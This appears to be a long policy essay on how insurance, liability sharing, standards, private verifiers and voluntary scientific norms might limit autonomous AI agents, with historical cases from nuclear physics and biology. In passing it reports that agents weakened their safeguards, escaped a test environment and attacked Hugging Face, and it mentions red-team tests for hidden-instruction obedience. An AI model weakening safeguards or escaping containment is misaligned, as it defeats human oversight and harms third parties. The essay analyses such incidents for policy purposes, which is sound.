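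One way to raise more money is to make developers pay for each other's disasters. The Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear reactors. After an accident, the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. If that isn't enough, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring it to about $16.3 billion.

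Weil would apply the same idea to frontier AI, so that each developer had a stake in how careful its rivals were. Suppose nine firms like the one in the example agree to share the bill, and one of them causes the $10 billion disaster. It loses its $2 billion, and the other eight pay $1 billion each. Each of those eight expects to lose $10 million a year because of that firm's agent, so it has a strong reason to want the firm to switch to a tool.

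But even if each firm wants its rivals to stop building agents, they may all keep building them. If all nine firms build agents, each gains $40 million a year but expects to lose $20 million from its own disasters and $80 million from the others'. They would all be better off if they all built tools instead. Yet a firm that switched alone would give up a net $20 million and still owe its share of the others' disasters, so none switches.

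Reactor owners behaved similarly. In 1975 Congress made them share the cost of accidents, but they did not start policing each other until after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks one reason is that they would have to pay only after an accident. A mutual could charge in advance instead. If it charged each of the nine firms $100 million a year for a fully insured agent, they would all choose tools.

The government can also agree to pay part of a very large loss. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses, up to $100 billion a year in total. Weil suggests Congress could choose a different limit for AI. This would help victims, but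 it would also subsidize the most dangerous agents if it copied the terrorism program, which charges insurers little for the protection and collects only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism program has made American insurers less careful than insurers in countries with similar programs.

For losses that nobody can cover, Weil relies on punitive damages for near misses and on continued public oversight. He also argues that the precautions an insurer would demand against ordinary accidents would prevent many of the worst ones. The attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI's agents had weakened safeguards and got out of their test environment, and he thinks the gravest disasters would involve the same failures. This is plausible, but it is an argument for better containment. To prevent another such attack, an insurer could ask OpenAI to seal its test environment properly,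 and OpenAI could still test as many agents as before.

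## Do insurers reduce risk in practice, and will they cover AI agents?

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data theft, has a much less encouraging record of reducing risk than the fire, boiler and reactor insurance that supporters of regulation by insurance often cite. It is also a closer match for AI agents, because it too deals with software that changes every year.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts, argue that cyber insurers mostly helped their customers limit their liability without making them harder to hack. They expect insurers to do the same for most harm from AI agents, except for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be common enough for insurers to build reliable statistics.

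### What cyber insurers couldn't see

US state laws required companies to report thefts of personal data, but not most other attacks, such as espionage and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Most victims kept quiet about these attacks because they feared bad publicity and lawsuits. Data breaches were the only incidents insurers could count, so the first cyber policies covered little else.

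Insurers later built their own records of claims, but criminals kept changing their methods. Ransomware claims rose far more than insurers expected in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers may also have made the problem worse. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, relays the criticism that insurers financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms.

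Higher premiums can still improve security if careful companies can avoid them, but mostly they couldn't. Insurers judged a company's security from a long questionnaire, which might show that it used multi-factor authentication but not whether it had set it up properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for cover, then spends $50,000 a year on security that halves its expected claims. If its revenue hasn't changed, it still pays $200,000, and the insurer keeps the savings from lower claims. An insurer that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing the customer to a rival that asked fewer questions.

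Insurers also had little evidence about which defenses worked, partly because of lawyers. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods say lawyers dominate these investigations partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential. After a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to share its investigators' report with the people suing it. Lawyers responded by limiting what investigators put in writing after later breaches, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). This may protect a company in court, but it makes the problem harder for the company to fix, and the insurer may never learn which safeguard failed.

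All of these problems could be worse for AI. The victim of an attack may never find out that an AI wrote the malware, and experts agree even less about how to make an agent safe than about how to secure a network. Most insurers don't employ people who could inspect an agent.

### Better tools, but fewer hacks?

Trout, who works for the insurer AIUC, accepts much of this history but thinks it is out of date. He says that cyber insurers no longer rely only on annual questionnaires, but also continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. He adds that they have settled on some required controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' nervousness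 about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard.

This is decent evidence that insurers now know more and demand more, but weaker evidence that hackers do less damage. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can become profitable by tripling its premiums, even if its customers are no safer. Trout's reply doesn't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which would be a better test. CSIS contradicts Trout, concluding in 2026 that cyber insurers still had no tools for inspecting their customers' security from the inside. But CSIS relies heavily on Schwarcz and Wolff, so it isn't much of an independent check.

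Trout concedes the point about lawyers and thinks only the law can fix it, by requiring companies to disclose incidents and making it clearer who is liable. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting, and both sides praise California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on their safeguards. Insurers may therefore need some government help before they can do a regulator's work, though requiring companies to report is much milder than requiring them to get permission.

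Continuous scanning could help insurers enforce the tool-only norm. An insurer with access to a customer's systems could see when an employee switched an agent to full auto-approval, and could raise the premium that day. But human approval would probably be harder to require than multi-factor authentication, which adds a few seconds to each login and removes nothing the customer wanted. Human approval takes away much of the time that an agent saves, so an insurer that insisted on it would probably lose customers unless all its competitors did the same.

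Trout also hopes that insurers will test AI systems themselves, but they can't always get access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to vetted users. In June, according to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, along with public tests that had become too easy, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

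### The end of silent cover

For years, ordinary business policies paid for losses caused by AI because they didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A report led by AIUC found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies (summarized in Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells dedicated cover for agents, so it benefits if people think their existing policies are inadequate. The report also has co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell agents.

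Whatever the true percentage, silent cover favors agents, because a business pays the same premium whether or not it uses them.

Insurers are now trying to get out of this. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers can adopt. Its forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property:

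| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under policies for a company's products and completed work |

These forms treat tools and agents alike. They define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I". *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributes to another injury, the insurer may refuse to pay because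 AI was involved. It could presumably do so even if a manager had read and approved the AI's advice, so the company would gain no coverage by keeping a person in charge.

Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff might trigger it just by claiming that AI was involved. *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers exclusions* (The Insurer, 2025) notes that Frederick Mutual's exclusion defines AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

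An exclusion that applied only to agents would be much more useful to supporters of the norm, because a business could keep its cover by using tools instead of agents. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. The drafters will face the familiar problem of defining an agent.

### How many businesses have lost cover?

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that regulators approved just over 41% of filings from January 1 to April 21 and rejected less than 1%. Regulators presumably hadn't decided on the rest yet. The two counts probably cover different sets of requests, but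 neither suggests that regulators are resisting much.

Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. The review counted filings, each of which could affect thousands of customers or none.

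About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's ordinary policy has reached its limit. Cover may therefore disappear first for the largest accidents, where insurance was supposed to help most.

Exclusions may not spread as far as the filings suggest, because an insurer that refuses to cover AI will struggle to sell policies to businesses that use AI for everything. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises the insurer Relm, doubts that insurers will treat AI as they treated cyber risk, which they excluded from ordinary policies and then covered separately. She told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that AI is too general-purpose for that. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini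 (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. The analysts behind the 41% figure expect some insurers to restore cover for AI that a customer discloses and can audit.

A business that loses its insurance cover can't easily recover its losses from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a business pays $50,000 a year for an agent and the agent sends $2 million to the wrong account, the business can recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI under those terms. Without insurance, it has a good reason to have someone check each large payment.

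That is the effect the norm's supporters want, but it comes from insurers leaving the market instead of regulating it. Without insurance, third parties harmed by an agent may also go uncompensated if the business can't afford to pay.

### What the specialists sell

A few insurers will cover AI explicitly. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the AI does worse. Armilla, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, covers up to $25 million per customer for AI that underperforms, makes things up or breaks regulations. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage for AI agents.

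Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 that covers lawsuits over generative AI. It planned to cover claims for financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data. It aimed the policy at businesses that use other companies' AI, and said it would not yet cover developers. It also promised not to conduct "invasive" audits. Schwarcz and Wolff blame shallow inspections in cyber insurance on this kind of competition for customers. By contrast, AXA XL's addition to a cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that just use ChatGPT.

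Coverage limits across the market range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS. These limits are the most that sellers offer, so they don't show how much cover customers buy or how many claims insurers have paid. The biggest developers can get more. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds in a copyright settlement.

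It is also small for the firm with $2 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. A fair premium for $50 million of cover would be $500,000 a year. Even at 10% of the insured amount, the highest price Trout heard from insurers for catastrophe cover, the premium would be $5 million. Added to the $20 million a year that the firm already expects to lose, that makes $25 million, which is less than the extra $40 million the agent earns over the tool. At the same rate, $300 million of cover would cost $30 million. That could make the firm choose the tool if insuring the tool cost less than $10 million, but no law requires the firm to buy either amount of cover.

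AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. It also warns that agents' abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

### AIUC-1

In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard it wrote to decide which agents it will insure. It has more than 50 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

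Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells the audits. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps fill them. It then attacks the agent to see whether the agent will leak data, obey hidden instructions or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the company needs a new audit each year. On paper, this process clearly improves on the old cyber questionnaires.

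The requirement most relevant to autonomy covers an agent's use of tools. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists safeguards against unauthorized actions and against decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The electricity customer's agent might violate this requirement by signing a two-year contract if its developer had limited it to contracts of a year or less. But if its intended scope included signing the cheapest contract of any length, it could presumably sign for two years without asking her and still comply. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents that act on their own, so it can make them keep to their limits but isn't meant to turn them into tools.

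The security executive Lenny Zeltser also doubts the independence of AIUC-1. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which products to submit and how much of the surrounding system to include. The company also picks its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took money from the companies they rated.

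AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified dangerous agents. Weil gives the same reason for preferring insurers to auditors. It is a good reason as long as AIUC pays a large share of the claims itself. If AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, it will still earn money from each new certificate but lose much less when an agent does harm.

### Does anyone charge for autonomy?

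Little public evidence suggests that any of these insurers charges more for an agent that works with less supervision. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. A developer could earn those terms by making its agent more secure, without requiring human approval for any more of its actions.

Munich Re's approach may slightly favor tools over agents because it requires a measurable error rate. An error rate is easy to define for the mortgage-screening program Munich Re insures, but much harder for a general-purpose agent whose tasks change every day. However, the requirement favors narrow systems whether or not anyone supervises them, so a mortgage screener that ran unattended for years would still be insurable.

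The sellers are open about wanting to help agents spread. Kvist said certification gives businesses a reason to adopt AI sooner. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, an advertisement for its audits, invites companies to "Certify your AI agents for enterprise trust." Sigman recommends AIUC-1 to companies whose customers demand proof that their AI is under control. Trout describes the new insurers as filling a "trust gap" between young AI companies and wary buyers. The premium is therefore partly a marketing expense for developers, and buyers may need the most reassurance about more autonomous agents.

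If ordinary insurers excluded agents but kept covering tools, companies would need a separate policy for agents, and its price would be the closest thing to a charge for autonomy. The most expensive such policies cost several hundred thousand dollars a year. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use comes to $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company with that much agent use for a single employee is unlikely to give up agents to avoid the premium.

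## Can standards and private certifiers hold the line?

Insurers writing conditions into policies and courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care need a description of what careful developers do. Technical standards can provide one. The people who write them usually can't punish anyone for ignoring them, so a standard matters only once somebody else requires it.

Suppose a standards body publishes a rule that an agent must get a person's approval before spending more than $100 or signing a contract longer than a month. The electricity customer's bank could refuse to let an agent into her account unless its developer had agreed by contract to follow the rule. A city buying agents for its benefits office could put the rule in its purchasing terms, and the developer might build the approval step into every copy it sold rather than maintain a separate version for one city. An insurer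 could make the rule a condition of cover, as AIUC does with its own standard, AIUC-1. If an agent that ignored the rule emptied someone's account, the victim's lawyer could cite the rule to the jury as evidence of what careful developers do.

Following a standard doesn't guarantee that a court will find a developer careful. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A victim could argue the same about AI developers if their standards let agents sign two-year contracts without approval. Juries would probably find that argument less convincing than a claim that a developer had ignored its own industry's rules.

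Legislation can also give a standard force without making anyone adopt it. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to oversee the most advanced AI models, would make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use widely accepted industry practices. They would have to follow the plan or pay up to $1 million for each day they violate it.

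### What NIST is standardizing

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a program on agents on February 17, 2026, the same day that Wen announced the Automaton. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work. First, NIST helps companies write voluntary standards and tries to keep the US in the lead at international standards bodies. Second, it works with the National Science Foundation to support open protocols that let agents and software from different makers work together. Third, it researches how agents can prove their identity and develops security tests that customers could use to compare products.

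None of this limits how long an agent may run or what it may do without asking. An agent could be secure, identifiable and compatible with everything else on the market without ever asking a person for approval.

The work on authorization comes closest to limiting agents. In early 2026 NIST invited comments on a paper about how to establish which agent is making a request and what its owner has allowed it to do. The electricity customer could use such a system to restrict her agent to comparing tariffs, but she could also use it to let the agent sign everything.

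Proof of identity might help the norm's supporters more. The Automaton can rent servers without an account because nobody asks who owns it. If agents could prove whom they act for, server companies and payment networks could turn away any agent without a human owner, and victims would know whom to sue.

Supporters of the norm can object that such standards will mostly put more agents into use. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* does list wide adoption as an aim, and it warns that adoption could be "stunted" if people don't trust agents or agents don't work together. It also promises meetings with particular industries about what is holding back adoption.

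More adoption could outweigh the gain in safety. If standards halved the number of accidents per agent but tripled the number of agents, total accidents would rise by half. The real numbers could be much better. But anyone who shares Buterin's worry that machines will end up making the decisions would count the extra agents as a loss even if total accidents fell.

The objection is weaker if agents will spread with or without standards. People installed OpenClaw, and some malicious add-ons for it, without waiting for certification. For agents like that, a security standard would prevent some harm and probably wouldn't attract many more users.

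A standard that limited autonomy would probably need a law behind it, since the companies writing voluntary standards want to sell agents. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the NIST center that runs the agent program require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think the center could use its powers under the bill to ban fully automated AI research. The center's requirements would be mandatory, unlike NIST's present guidelines.

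### Private regulators for hire

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that private firms write and enforce the detailed rules for AI. A government would set the required outcomes and make AI companies buy regulation from private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Hadfield and Clark argue that AI is too fast-moving, complex and global for ordinary regulation, and that a market would attract money and talent to the problem. They say this differs from self-regulation because the government, not the AI company, decides which outcomes the rules must achieve.

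For example, a government might allow agents one unauthorized payment per million. One private regulator might require a person to approve every payment, while another might require software that blocks suspicious ones. If both met the target, developers would hire whichever cost them less, usually the one that let agents do more by themselves. So a market in regulation could make agents safer and still favor them over tools. A government that wanted tools would have to make human approval the target, and would again have to define what counts as approval.

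Hadfield and Clark concede in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model won't work in all circumstances. Rare catastrophes look like a hard case, because a private regulator could do its job badly for decades before anyone could tell from the results.

Dean Ball sets out his version, "private governance," in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Weil, Ball compares it to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Ball lists Fathom as one of his three affiliations. Under such laws, government-approved private bodies certify AI developers against safety goals. Legislators call these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

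Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have given developers a shield from liability if a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general certified that they met its standards. The bill failed in 2026.

Weil objects that a developer with a shield has no reason to do more for safety than the shield requires. A shield could also favor agents. The firm with $2 billion in assets already comes out $20 million a year ahead by building the agent, after subtracting $20 million in expected disaster payments. If a certificate costing $5 million a year shielded it from those payments, it would be $35 million ahead. The shield would favor tools only if certifiers refused to certify agents, or required so much human approval that the agents became tools.

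Connecticut passed a milder law in the spring of 2026. Over several years, its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't shield it completely, so a jury could presumably still find a certified developer careless. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

### Verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan led the original federal bill. Its rules on IVOs would apply only to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Conway would be exempt, but some developers of the models its Automaton runs on might not be.

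Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it access to staff, records and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of that response. The developer would face a fine for failing to answer. The bill did not specify when a developer would have to adopt the recommendations, leaving that to later regulations.

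The IVO would also examine models that a developer used only internally, so it might have looked at OpenAI's safeguards before the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk slightly favors tools. It covers cyberattacks and thefts that do more than $1 billion of damage, but only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". A tool whose user approved each step would fall outside that part of the definition. A significant new feature could also require a new risk assessment, so a developer that turned its tool into an agent might need one.

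But an IVO would pass any model whose expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without comparing an agent with a tool. Suppose a model would bring society $500 million a year in benefits as an agent, with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, or $460 million as a tool with no such risk. The agent would pass because its benefits are five times the expected harm of $100 million, even though society would be $60 million a year better off with the tool.

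Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the revision keeps the IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It would also leave stronger state laws in force. The July version would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, according to Capitol Releases. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

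The revision falls short of what many safety groups want. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards because they don't trust AI companies to write the rules for their own products. An IVO would satisfy the demand for audits if it were independent of the developer it audited.

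### Who pays the verifier?

In most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Weil, like Zeltser on AIUC-1, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell bundled mortgages as a safe investment needed a good rating, and it could shop around for an agency willing to give one. Strict agencies risked losing business, so competition pushed them all toward leniency. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, but Weil thinks that works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want an honest test. Agents can do their worst damage to people who didn't buy them, which gives buyers less reason to insist on one.

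Defenders reply that a lenient IVO can lose its license. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a license "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". The July text would have required each IVO to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The Under Secretary would have had to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified proved unacceptably dangerous. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. That gives an IVO a good reason to record what it finds, although it might protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of.

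How well the threat of losing its license deters an IVO depends on how often the government would notice lenient reports. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer that will switch to a rival if it gets a bad report, and the IVO's license is worth $200 million in future business. If only a disaster would expose a lenient report, and the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, leniency costs the IVO an expected $2 million a year but protects $10 million in fees. The expected loss exceeds the fees only if the chance of losing the license is above 5% a year, so the government would have to catch lenient IVOs before a disaster happened.

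Victims could not make up the difference by suing either. The July text made licensed IVOs immune from all claims over a catastrophe except those for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of that. By contrast, an insurer that had sold the firm $3 billion of cover would expect to lose $30 million a year on the same agent.

Weil replies to the defenders that catching lenient IVOs takes a public body with enough expertise to challenge their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, it would have much less reason to hire private verifiers.

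This is a serious problem for the defenders, but Weil overstates it a little. Checking some of an IVO's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The July text also let the Under Secretary order a second assessment to see whether it reproduced the first one's findings. Even an agency with few experts could notice that two verifiers had reached opposite conclusions. But the second verifier might be lenient too, because only a handful of developers are big enough to need an IVO, and it may hope to work for the same developer next year.

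Outside verifiers also need records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. For example, an IVO that arrived six months after a developer loosened its agents' permissions would need a log of who made the change and why.

### Auditors by December 31

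Some developers will have outside auditors before Congress passes anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, and to set up internal safety teams, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the September document that Trump called morally binding.

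The commitments are voluntary, so a company that picked a lenient auditor wouldn't break any law, and the auditor would have no license that could be revoked. Oddly, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The auditors could still check things that nobody outside these companies can see, such as whether an agent stops for approval where its developer says it does. But if the developer has never promised that its agents will stop, and the January standards don't require it, an agent that runs for days without asking for approval could pass the audit.

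## Which technologies have scientists restrained by norm instead of by law?

An audit can support the tool-only norm only after developers have agreed to limit their agents. Scientists have sometimes made such agreements among themselves, with little or no law behind them. These norms delayed some very tempting work, but several lasted a year or less, and the norms against editing human embryos and dimming the sun have weakened since companies got involved.

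### The uranium papers

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, they might set off a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard put this to him.

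Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April, Szilard and his friends had won over Niels Bohr, a rival group in Washington, two leading British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. Fermi still disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority.

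Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact against publishing. Joliot believed in open science, and if somebody else published first, his team would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A developer that builds only tools while its rivals build agents is in the same position. As far as Joliot knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact, and an inaccurate news report had convinced him that the Americans were already publishing. The US government's official history, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart, drawing on the French team's papers and recollections, found several reasons, any of which might have been enough.

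The Americans gave up withholding their results and published too. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments about what uranium might do.

A second attempt succeeded a year later, as the German army overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Breit's committee let the harmless papers through and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission without government involvement.

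The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. In the spring of 1940, Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but withheld the result after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough heavy water, which they used instead.

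The physicists, however, restrained publication, not research. Szilard was trying to get a reactor built the whole time. The government later took over both the research and the secrecy, and Congress wrote the secrecy into law in 1946.

### Splicing genes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put the experiment off after other biologists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that used DNA from tumor viruses.

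As far as anyone knows, no laboratory ignored the letter, though any well-equipped biology laboratory could have, probably without anyone noticing until it tried to publish. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, so the signers were giving up at least as much as they asked of others. They expected the pause to be short.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced it with safety rules. Risky experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made a stricter version of these rules a condition of its grants.

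University scientists who broke the rules could now lose their funding, but this threat didn't apply to private companies, which had no grants. In 1977 university researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the clones and started again. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to companies but passed none. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than biologists had feared.

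People often cite Asilomar as a model for AI. It let biologists continue gene splicing with more care, so the equivalent for AI would be safety rules for autonomous agents. Those rules would still allow agents, which would not satisfy anyone who wants developers to build only tools.

### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them.

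Only a few laboratories had the equipment to do this work safely, and most of them depended on public grants, so a breach would have been hard to hide from funders. The researchers extended the pause to a year. The advisory board withdrew its objection to revised versions of the papers in March 2012, and both journals had published them by the end of June. The researchers themselves declared the pause over in January 2013, but only for countries that had settled their safety rules.

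In October 2014 the US government stopped funding, for three years, experiments that might make flu and two other viruses more dangerous in this way. The pause didn't need the researchers' agreement, but it applied only to work the government paid for.

### Gene-edited babies

Scientists have kept up their norm against gene-edited babies for much longer. Crispr, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA, made it realistic in the early 2010s to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The child would pass the changes on to any descendants. In 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to try this until society broadly agreed to it and researchers had shown that it was safe.

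The restraint was never purely a norm, because many countries already banned the practice. For about a decade, the US Congress has attached to spending bills a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, broke the norm in 2018 by announcing the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had raised a public alarm. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. China later made implanting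 an edited embryo a specific crime. The breach therefore strengthened the norm at first, partly because governments backed it with more laws.

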